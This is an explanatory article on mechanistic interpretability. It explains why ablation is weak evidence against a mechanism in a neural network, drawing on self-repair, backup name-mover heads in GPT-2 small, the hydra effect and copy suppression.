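# Self-repair and backup circuits: why ablation is weak evidence that a neural network lacks a mechanism

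## What is ablation, and what is inferred from it?

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network does by disabling it. The researcher runs a trained network on some input, replaces one component's output with another value, and compares the result with that of a normal run. The term comes from biology and surgery, where it means removing tissue, and the computer scientist Allen Newell brought it into artificial intelligence in the 1970s. Ablation is now a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of trained networks.

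If performance falls after an ablation, researchers infer that the component matters. A null result, meaning no appreciable change, is weak evidence that a component of a language model doesn't matter, because other components often make up for the missing one. Researchers call this effect self-repair.

### How a transformer builds its output

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head can copy information from a name near the beginning of a sentence to a position at the end. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer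 perceptron), which processes each position separately using thousands of units called neurons. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

Most later work describes the way these parts combine as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did. Each component adds its output to the vector at its position, and the running sum is the residual stream. The heads of one layer work in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the work of one layer in two steps, which in plain notation are:

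middle = x + attention(x)

next = middle + MLP(middle)

After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every head and MLP layer.

The model then normalises this sum using LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm, which divides it by σ, a measure of the vector's overall size. It multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own. Researchers therefore either centre the logits on zero or use a logit margin, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, such as logit(Mary) − logit(John).

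The route from the stream to the logits is linear except for the rescaling. If we fix σ at its value from the normal run, each logit is a sum with one term per component, so we can say that a certain head contributed 0.5 to the logit for "Mary". But later components also take the stream as input, so changing one head's output changes what they receive and may change their terms in the sum too.

### What goes in the component's place

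A component here can be an attention head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a single neuron. To ablate a component, the researcher replaces its output with something else. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines the usual replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another input drawn at random.

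Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling remove slightly different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resampling substitutes a realistic output from a different text. The choice of method can change the result considerably, partly because a replacement value can introduce wrong information into later components as well as remove information they use.

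It is also easy to remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that one existing piece of code for ablating single heads zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so the slice contained a little of every head. On a simple copying task in GPT-2 small, the scores from this code had almost no correlation with those from a corrected version (r = 0.057), and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A null result from such code is no evidence about the head in question, even if the network does no self-repair.

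### Direct, indirect and total effect

Altering a component can change the output both directly, through the component's own term in the sum, and indirectly, through later components that take its output as input. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave general definitions of these two kinds of effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the definitions to neurons and attention heads in language models to trace gender bias. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used them to analyse ablation.

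Let Z be the component's output, z its normal value and z′ the replacement. Let M stand for all the other components, m for their values in the normal run, and m′ for the values they take under the ablation. Y is the output of interest, say the logit of the right answer, and "do" means that the researcher sets a value by hand. On a given input:

Total effect = Y(do Z = z′) − Y(do Z = z)

Direct effect = Y(do Z = z′, M = m) − Y(do Z = z)

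Indirect effect = Y(do Z = z, M = m′) − Y(do Z = z)

To measure the total effect, researchers change the component and let everything downstream respond. To measure the direct effect, they change the component and freeze everything else at its normal value. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the component at its normal value and set everything else to the values it would have had after the ablation.

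Plain ablation measures the total effect, since it freezes nothing. With σ fixed, researchers can calculate the direct effect from the component's term in the sum, without running the ablation. For example, zeroing a head whose term is 0.5 has a direct effect of −0.5. Researchers often leave out the sign and say the head has "a direct effect of 0.5".

Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. By Pearl's theorem, the total effect of moving from z to z′ equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of moving back from z′ to z. In a transformer with σ fixed, reversing the move only reverses the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total. Any gap between the total and direct effects must therefore come from later components, or from the rescaling once σ is free to change.

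In a 7-billion-parameter model tested on factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large for a component that matters, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and should also disrupt later components that use its output.

### Measuring self-repair

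Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this gap into a measure:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when the researcher ablates a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's own direct effect. Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one from unrelated text, which has almost no direct effect on the correct token's logit, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing else in the network changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The rest of the network has compensated for three fifths of the loss, and a researcher who looked only at the ablation result would estimate the head's importance at 0.2.

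If the logit had instead fallen by 0.8, the formula would give a self-repair of −0.3. Rushing and Nanda prefer to call this downstream breakage, since later components did worse without the head. If the logit had not changed at all, self-repair would be 0.5, and the ablation would have shown no effect even though the head had been contributing.

The formula measures only how much the network replaces a head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the logits. Some heads are useful mainly because later heads need the information they supply. Their direct effect is close to zero, so the formula cannot show how much of that information the network has replaced. Rushing and Nanda consider this focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

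### The inference from a null result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a component produces some behaviour, ablates it, and sees no appreciable change. The argument then goes like this:

1. If the component produced the behaviour, removing it would harm the behaviour.
2. Removing it did not harm the behaviour.
3. Therefore the component does not produce the behaviour.

The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. Much research practice relies on the assumption that removal would do harm. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that researchers use ablations to infer a component's contribution in circuit discovery (finding the set of components that carries out a task), attribution (dividing the credit for an output among components) and unlearning evaluations (testing whether a model has really lost some piece of knowledge).

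Ablation tests how well a model could have done without a component, as Li and Janson point out. The model may do just as well without a component it normally uses, because other components can take over. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe resample ablation as a test of whether an activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and they limit the result to the kind of prompts that the researcher used. A component can be in use without being necessary, as researchers first saw in a group of name-copying heads in GPT-2 small.

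Whether an ablation appears to harm a behaviour also depends on how the researcher measures the harm. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where ablating a head can considerably reduce the model's confidence without changing its top answer. A researcher who only counted right answers could therefore have found no effect on either task. The log-probability of the right answer is continuous, so it could still have changed on both.

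When a sound ablation with a sensitive measure finds no effect, the most modest conclusion is that the component is not used, meaning that it contributes nothing to the behaviour in the intact model on these prompts. Self-repair casts doubt on even this conclusion, because the head in the worked example could contribute 0.5 and still have a total effect of zero. Rushing and Nanda admit that, if the repair is perfect, it becomes unclear whether the head is irrelevant or important but compensated for. But it seems wrong to call the head unused in any ordinary sense, because its output was part of the sum that produced the answer.

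People also conclude that the component could not do the job. This can be false even when the component is idle. A backup head contributes little to a task while the primary heads are in place and much more once they are gone. Ablating it in the intact model correctly shows that it was doing little or nothing there, but doesn't show that it is incapable. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component, and the same ablation effect of zero. The two differ only after the primary components are removed.

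The strongest conclusion is that no such mechanism exists anywhere in the network. This is often what people want to know, for instance when they ask whether a model plans ahead. The numbered argument does not support this conclusion, because it covers only a single component. Extending it to the whole network requires another premise, that the researcher tested every place where the mechanism could be, in every combination that could carry it. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time would fall far short of this. If two heads could each do the job alone, both might look dispensable when ablated separately. There are 10,296 pairs of heads to test, in addition to larger groups and the neurons in the MLP layers.

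## What happens when GPT-2 small loses the heads that copy a name?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first noticed self-repair in language models while working on *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject.

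The prompts came from 15 templates filled with common first names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit margin of 3.56. At that margin, the model gives the indirect object, "Mary", about 35 times the probability of the subject, "John".

### The circuit

A simple way to solve the task is to find the name that occurs twice, rule it out, and output the other one. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this.

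1. **Detecting the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position. Induction heads get the same information by another route. They attend to the word that came after the first "John", which previous token heads have already marked as following that name.
2. **Suppressing it.** At the last word of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information from the second "John". They pass it to the next group of heads, which then pay less attention to "John".
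3. **Copying the remaining name.** Three name mover heads, also at the last word, attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Researchers label heads by layer and place within the layer, counting both from zero. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues developed a technique called path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt, but let the output stage receive one head's activation from a prompt with three unrelated names. They held all the other heads at their normal values. Later MLPs could still respond to the change, so this measures slightly more than the direct effect defined earlier. The three name movers had the largest positive effects. They also copy names in general. When a name was fed through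 each name mover's weights, it came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The evidence for the second step is just as good. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' activations with ones from prompts that were identical except that Mary and John had swapped roles. The margin went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

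### Removing the name movers

Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some. To check, they mean-ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is correct but keeps the information that a name should come next.

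If these three heads do the copying, the model should have lost most of its margin. It lost 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the name movers removed. Heads that had made only a slight positive contribution to the answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also reduced support for the answer less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to contribute positively to it. Wang and colleagues used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads that had a positive effect above 2% and belonged to no other group. They suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to such losses.

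The eight backup heads behave differently from one another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff for including them was arbitrary. In the intact model, four behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favors "John", the wrong answer, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John".

At least two of the eight heads cannot have changed their output in response to the ablation. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, and none of the name movers is in an earlier layer, so neither head receives anything from the heads that Wang and colleagues removed. They may have been included in the eight because they already contributed a little before the ablation, or because the later MLPs and the final normalisation treated their output differently after it.

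### How much of the loss is hidden

Gong and colleagues measured the same circuit again in 2026 and separated the contributions of the different groups. Their intact model had a margin of 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. The heads' direct contributions to the margin changed far more:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
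| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads don't add up exactly to the margin, because the MLPs and the original token vector contribute too.)

The name movers contributed 2.52, nearly the size of the whole margin, but ablating them reduced the margin by only 0.28 because the rest of the network made up for 89% of the loss. The backup heads account for only about half of this compensation, since their contribution rose by 1.11 while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. The common description of eight backup heads replacing three name movers is therefore a little misleading.

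Ablation can also rank heads in the wrong order of importance. Gong and colleagues found that removing three randomly chosen heads could do as much damage as removing the name movers. But removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin by 1.31, and removing the induction heads lowered it by 1.34. A researcher who ranked these groups by ablation would put the name movers last, even though they write the answer. One plausible reason is that the backup heads can replace the name movers but still depend on the other two groups for information about which name to avoid.

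The backup heads look just as dispensable when the name movers are left in place. Removing all eight backups lowers the margin by 0.30, but removing them together with the name movers lowers it by 1.30. That is 1.9 times the 0.67 we get by ablating the eleven heads one at a time and adding up the effects. Even with all eleven removed, about half of the original margin remains.

The MLPs, which Wang and colleagues otherwise left intact, show a similar pattern. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together lowered the margin to −1.1, and the model could no longer do the task.

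Margins from different papers are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and mean ablation, and found that the margin fell 5% from 3.56. Gong and colleagues used a single template and zero ablation, and found that it fell 11% from 2.57. The choice of prompts alone can make a large difference. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) used the same published groups of heads to test predictions about ablation. GPT-2 small preferred the right name 97.7% of the time on its eight standard templates and 86.7% on its eight new ones. On the worst new template, the rate was 57.8%, not much better than guessing between the two names.

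Erramilli also tried to predict the effect of removing combinations of heads that were not in the training data. Adding up a fixed effect for each head gave an average error of 0.486 logits. Counting the missing heads in each group and allowing the groups to interact reduced the error to 0.395. The interactions matter, although most of the error remained.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The backup heads created a problem for Wang and colleagues' own explanation. A natural way to check a proposed circuit is to run it alone and see whether it still does the task. They did this by mean-ablating every head outside the circuit. Let F be the average margin, M the whole model and C the circuit. They called a circuit faithful if this gap is small:

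|F(M) − F(C)|

For their 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's margin of 3.56.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. If a researcher finds only one of them, that circuit will get a perfect score for faithfulness because it does the whole task alone, even though the explanation leaves out half of the mechanism. We can expose the omission by removing the known circuit from both the researcher's account and the real model. Nothing is left in the account, so according to it the model should fail, but the real model still produces the answer using the second circuit.

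Wang and colleagues turned this into a second criterion, completeness. For every set K of components in the circuit, this gap should also be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The circuit should behave like the model, both when the two are intact and when they are damaged in the same way.

A circuit can match the whole model when both are intact but not when the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. But removing the name movers leaves the simpler circuit with no heads to copy the answer, while the whole model still performs almost as well as before. Someone who cared only about faithfulness would have had good reason to prefer the simpler circuit, and would never have learned about the backups.

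The full circuit does better, but it isn't complete either. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. The gaps were small when they chose K at random or removed one whole group of heads at a time. They then used a greedy search, which added heads to K one by one to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. The sets it found were hard to interpret. One combined two name movers with two induction heads and a previous token head. Evidently the model has ways of doing the task, or of compensating for damage, that the 26 heads don't capture.

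Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, reached a similar view after a stricter test that preserved only the direct interactions between heads in the circuit and a list of permitted inputs. The margin fell to an average of 0.83, or 22% of the original, and varied very widely. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is still among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a good way to describe them briefly.

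Both criteria also depend on the type of ablation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over IOI sentences treats the output of a name as given and tests only which name the model chooses. A head that helps the model output a name at all could therefore look irrelevant under mean ablation and important under zero ablation.

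### Are the backup heads really backups?

Wang and colleagues already had some evidence that backup heads help the intact model, although the word "backup" suggests that they sit idle until other heads are ablated. They ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once, so that the model could predict the second half by copying from the first. Most of the name movers and backup heads contributed to these predictions without any ablation.

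Rushing and Nanda later found cases in more general text where the backup heads move names with nothing ablated, but they don't report how often this happens. They also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which amounts to deleting everything in between. The backup heads then began to copy the name. They concluded that both groups of heads probably respond to the same signal, and that on IOI prompts the name movers usually respond to it first.

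If this is right, "backup" describes what a head does on a certain kind of prompt, and the same head may be a primary name mover on other prompts. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, head 10.6 attended strongly to "Mary" even in the intact model but contributed only 0.07 to the margin. With the name movers ablated, it contributed 0.21. Ablating 10.6 alone on ordinary IOI prompts would give little evidence that it can copy names. Ahmad and colleagues retested the circuit and argue that several of the backup heads were already working against the name movers in the intact model.

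The list of eight is probably incomplete. Gong and colleagues looked for dormant name copiers without removing anything, by checking which heads attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, yet contribute little. They found five, including two, 11.1 and 11.6, that were not on Wang and colleagues' list. After the name movers were removed, the five as a group increased their contribution about four times as much as similar heads from the same layers. IOI in GPT-2 small is the only circuit with documented backup labels, so a method that correctly identifies 11.1 as a backup would score worse on the standard test for doing so.

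## How common and how complete is self-repair?

The name movers are three heads in one small model doing one narrow task, so we can't infer from them how often ablation hides a component's contribution. Two broader studies, from 2023 and 2024, found self-repair well beyond GPT-2 small, but it usually made up for only part of the effect lost to ablation.

### Whole layers and factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact collection, leaving off the end of each for the model to supply. For example, the model should complete "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball".

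They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn on every prompt. Ablating an attention layer removes all of its heads at once, a much larger intervention than removing one head. They took the replacement outputs from 15 other prompts and averaged the results, because the results varied widely from one replacement to another. They recorded the change in the logit of the model's top prediction.

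The fall caused by removing a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct effect on the answer, and the two were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct effect of every layer after each ablation. In one example they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit that the name isn't quite accurate, since sometimes only one layer's contribution grows, and the growth doesn't usually make up for the whole loss. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the top prediction also lowered it less after the ablation.

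A few examples don't show how general the effect is, so McGrath and colleagues measured it for every layer and prompt. They defined the compensation for an ablation as a sum over all later layers:

compensation = sum of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line predicting the compensation from the layer's direct effect before removal. The slope of this line is the share of the lost contribution that later layers restore. With a slope of 0.7, removing a layer that contributed 2.0 logits would lower the final logit by only 0.6.

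The fit was best at layer 23, where the size of the layer's contribution on a given prompt explained 92% of the variance in how strongly later layers responded to its removal. The slope, which measures how much of the loss was restored, was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so the repair there was incomplete. Repair was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

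The pattern did not hold in the early layers or the last few. Early layers had almost no direct effect to restore, although ablating them did a lot of damage. The last few layers had few layers after them that could compensate.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though the discoverers of the backup heads had suspected it was. But McGrath and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of prompt, and removing a whole layer might cause a response that removing a single head would not.

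### Single heads and ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text to test GPT-2 models, Llama-7B and several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The text came from the Pile, the large collection on which the Pythia models were trained, and for Pythia-1B they used one million tokens. They resample-ablated one head at a time and compared each head's average direct effect with the average fall in the logit of the correct next token. For many heads the fall was smaller than the direct effect, a sign of self-repair.

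Averages over all tokens can be misleading, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 logit on 2% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Its average direct effect is 0.02, and small irrelevant changes on the other 98% could easily hide any repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair on these tokens for many heads in the later layers, across all the model families.

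This choice makes sense for studying what happens when a head matters most, but the results may overstate how much repair happens in other cases. Rushing and Nanda expect one source of repair, the final normalisation, to be stronger when the head's direct effect is high.

Even on the selected tokens, repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. Rushing and Nanda say that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is plainly false. They illustrate this by plotting 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Later components compensated for heads 20.6 and 22.11 on average, but the amount ranged from almost nothing to more than was lost. When they overcompensated, the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it.

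Head 20.14 is more worrying. Rushing and Nanda found that it had considerable direct effects, but these had no clear relation to what happened when they ablated it. They suggest that the network may repair some heads almost completely. They chose the four heads by hand, so we can't tell from the plots how common such heads are.

A single percentage like the 70% for Chinchilla's middle layers would be misleading for heads. Rushing and Nanda found that dividing the repair by the direct effect gives absurd results. If a head's direct effect on some token is 0.01 and later components happen to add 0.2, the repair is 2,000%. A few tokens like this can dominate the average.

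*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks from a vision model with random disturbances of the same size, and finds that compensation depends on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance alone. Compensation also varies with model size, at least for the heads that retrieve a name in the IOI task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia-410M made up for all of a 0.5-logit loss, while the 12-billion-parameter Pythia made up for only about a quarter of it.

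### Where repair seems weak or absent

The first layer of a language model is very hard to replace. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and tested the models on a million tokens of the Pile. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues think this layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. If so, later layers would have no usable input without it.

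Robustness of this kind isn't necessarily self-repair, because a model would also do well without a layer that contributed little. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found a way to tell the two apart in six transformers that make predictions from tables of data. They trained a separate decoder for each layer to read off a prediction at every depth. Skipping a redundant layer should not make the prediction worse at any depth, whereas if later layers repair the loss, the prediction should get worse and then recover.

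Balef and colleagues saw such recoveries after skipping middle and late layers, but generally not after skipping the first layer. Two of the six models were less affected than the others by the loss of an early layer. Both process the data more before it reaches the main stack of layers, which may leave less for the first layer to do.

Rushing and Nanda remark that previous token heads and induction heads also don't seem to have self-repair. They suggest that these heads may do such basic work that a model has dedicated heads for it. But they describe the observation as anecdotal, and later experiments make it doubtful for induction heads.

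*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; unrelated to the IOI study) measured how much better GPT-2 small predicted a sequence of 128 random tokens when the sequence was repeated than when it first appeared. Mean-ablating the five known induction heads removed 60.8% of this improvement. Mean-ablating 30 heads, including those five, removed 94.7%, while mean-ablating random groups of 30 heads typically removed about 2%.

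So nearly two fifths of the copying ability survived the loss of all five known induction heads. It's less clear that this was self-repair, because the other heads may have been copying all along and not changed their behaviour when the five were removed. Some of the 25 may only supply information to heads that copy.

Gong and colleagues tested more directly whether other heads respond. After removing a group of heads, they froze one of the remaining heads at its normal output and measured how much further performance fell. A further drop meant that the head's response to the ablation had been helping. They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads, and compared the results with a method for predicting which heads would help.

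The predictions agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, and on average for all four kinds of head. This would be surprising if nothing compensated for induction heads. But the agreement was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12, and a correlation doesn't measure how much of the loss the other heads restored. We can conclude only that induction heads probably have some backup, which may be too small or irregular to notice in casual experiments.

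### Can a network replace missing information?

McGrath and colleagues measured the repair of direct effects, as did Rushing and Nanda. Neither measured the repair of intermediate features, the information that components pass to later ones, so it could be common and still not show up in their results. Suppose a head has no direct effect, but ablating it would lower the logit by 2 if nothing replaced the information it supplies. Another head replaces half of that information, so the logit falls by only 1. The network has repaired half the damage, but the formula from the first section gives a self-repair of −1 − 0 = −1, which Rushing and Nanda would class as downstream breakage.

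The lack of measured repair in early layers is hard to interpret. Early layers affect the model's output mostly through later layers, and the formula can't separate damage that nothing repaired from damage that would have been worse without repair.

McGrath and colleagues left open whether there is a hydra effect for features. When they ablated an attention layer, most later attention layers contributed about as much as before. Those layers may never have used the missing features, or the layer that compensated for the lost logits may have replaced the features as well. They note that deciding between these explanations would require ablating several layers together.

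Most studies look for compensation only after deleting something, as Ahmad and colleagues observe. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with ordinary runs of intact models. It also compares the full vectors that layers write, which include information for later layers as well as direct contributions to the next token. This work is relevant to how common and complete self-repair is, but doesn't settle the question.

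They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. They averaged it over about 100,000 tokens for each pair of layers. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If two such vectors are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. This similarity is well outside the range expected by chance, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, would almost always have a similarity between −0.05 and 0.05.

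The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and did not extend to layers further apart. GPT-2, the model in which researchers discovered self-repair, is unusual in not showing this opposition, as are Microsoft's Phi models.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. When they removed it completely, the next layer instead wrote partly in the same direction as the missing output. This reversal was strongest in the earlier layers, where measurements of direct effects find little repair.

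Patrawala and colleagues are cautious about concluding that early layers replace each other's features. Removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the reversal may come from a different mechanism than the ordinary opposition. A vector that points partly in the right direction may also lack the particular information that later layers need. A follow-up, *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), separates the response into several parts and finds that one of them, a damping of what the layer reads, is not specific to the previous layer's output.

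These experiments cover more recent models than the original studies, but they measure the similarity of vectors, so they don't give a figure for Llama 3 or Qwen2 comparable to the earlier 70%. The measurements of repaired logits described here only cover models with up to 12 billion parameters. None of these numbers necessarily applies to the much larger models now in use.

### What partial repair means for a researcher

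Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it may seem. A researcher looking for a circuit mainly needs to know which components are important, and a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits and the network restores 70% of this after ablation. The measured effect is still 0.6 logits, which stands out among heads with effects of 0.05. McGrath and colleagues likewise expect automated searches based on ablation to retain some signal, because the compensation they measured was typically below 100%.

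Borderline components are harder to judge. If one head contributes 0.30 logits and another contributes 0.20, and the network restores 70% of the first contribution and 10% of the second, ablation gives effects of 0.09 and 0.18. This reverses their ranking, and a researcher who keeps every head with an effect above 0.1 would discard the more important one. Multiplying all the results by the same correction factor wouldn't help, because the amount of repair differs so much between heads.

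Repair may still hide some large contributions. Rushing and Nanda found that repair was partial on average over broad text, but they warn that it may be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts. Circuit researchers often work with such prompts, and on the IOI prompts the network made up for 89% of the loss of the name movers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If they are right, a researcher who finds no effect on a narrow task can't rule out a large contribution just because repair is usually partial.

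## Which parts of the network make up for the loss?

Self-repair can come only from later components or from the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda therefore split the self-repair of a head into three parts:

self-repair = change in later heads' direct effects + change in later MLPs' direct effects + effect of the final normalisation

A later component can restore the logit by adding more support for the answer or by subtracting less. Researchers have found heads that add more, and heads and MLP neurons that subtract less. They have also found that the normalisation has a surprisingly large effect.

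Adding more and subtracting less can give exactly the same ablation result. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model, in which one component contributes x and a later component responds with f:

output = x + f

Suppose an earlier component normally contributes x = 2 to the output, and ablation sets x to 0. If a later component always cancels it by contributing f = −x, the output is 0 before and after the ablation. If the later component instead contributes 0 when x is 2 and 2 when x is 0, the output is 2 before and after. Ablation has no effect in either case, but only in the second can the later component produce the answer by itself.

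### Later heads that copy the answer

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-known case of later heads taking over. Their response depends on where they attend. A head sets this by comparing a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position. It computes both queries and keys from the residual stream, so an earlier head can change where a later head attends by writing to the stream.

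McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, used GPT-2 small's weights to work out how the name movers affect later heads. For 141 names, they combined the matrices that determine what a name mover writes with those that determine where a later head attends. When a name mover copies a name, its output makes the backup heads attend less to that name, so without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. The name movers only partly suppress this attention, since Gong and colleagues found that backup head 10.6 gives the right name 29% of its attention even in the intact model.

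McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads respond to the prediction itself, meaning the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". They removed only that part from the input to the later heads' queries, and most backup heads' contributions hardly changed. Something else in the name movers' output must matter more, but the researchers don't know what it represents.

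Rushing and Nanda think that the name movers and backup heads respond to the same signal. They suggest, as a speculative idea, that the first head to do the task also marks the task as done in its output. One head in GPT-2 medium, 21.1, behaves somewhat like this. When they added the head's own output to its input, its direct effect fell, and it fell further the more they added. But other heads reinforced themselves instead.

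MLPs sometimes contribute more to repair than attention does. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32 in the Chinchilla model, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit. Later attention layers played a much larger part when the ablated layer was early.

### Copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the right answer on IOI prompts. McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 does something useful on ordinary text, which they call copy suppression. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love", partly because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

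The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, when head 10.7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. Copy suppression is probably the head's main role, though not its only one.

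On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 therefore attend to "Mary" and suppress it, though not enough to change the model's answer. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two heads suppress it less, and this restores part of the lost margin.

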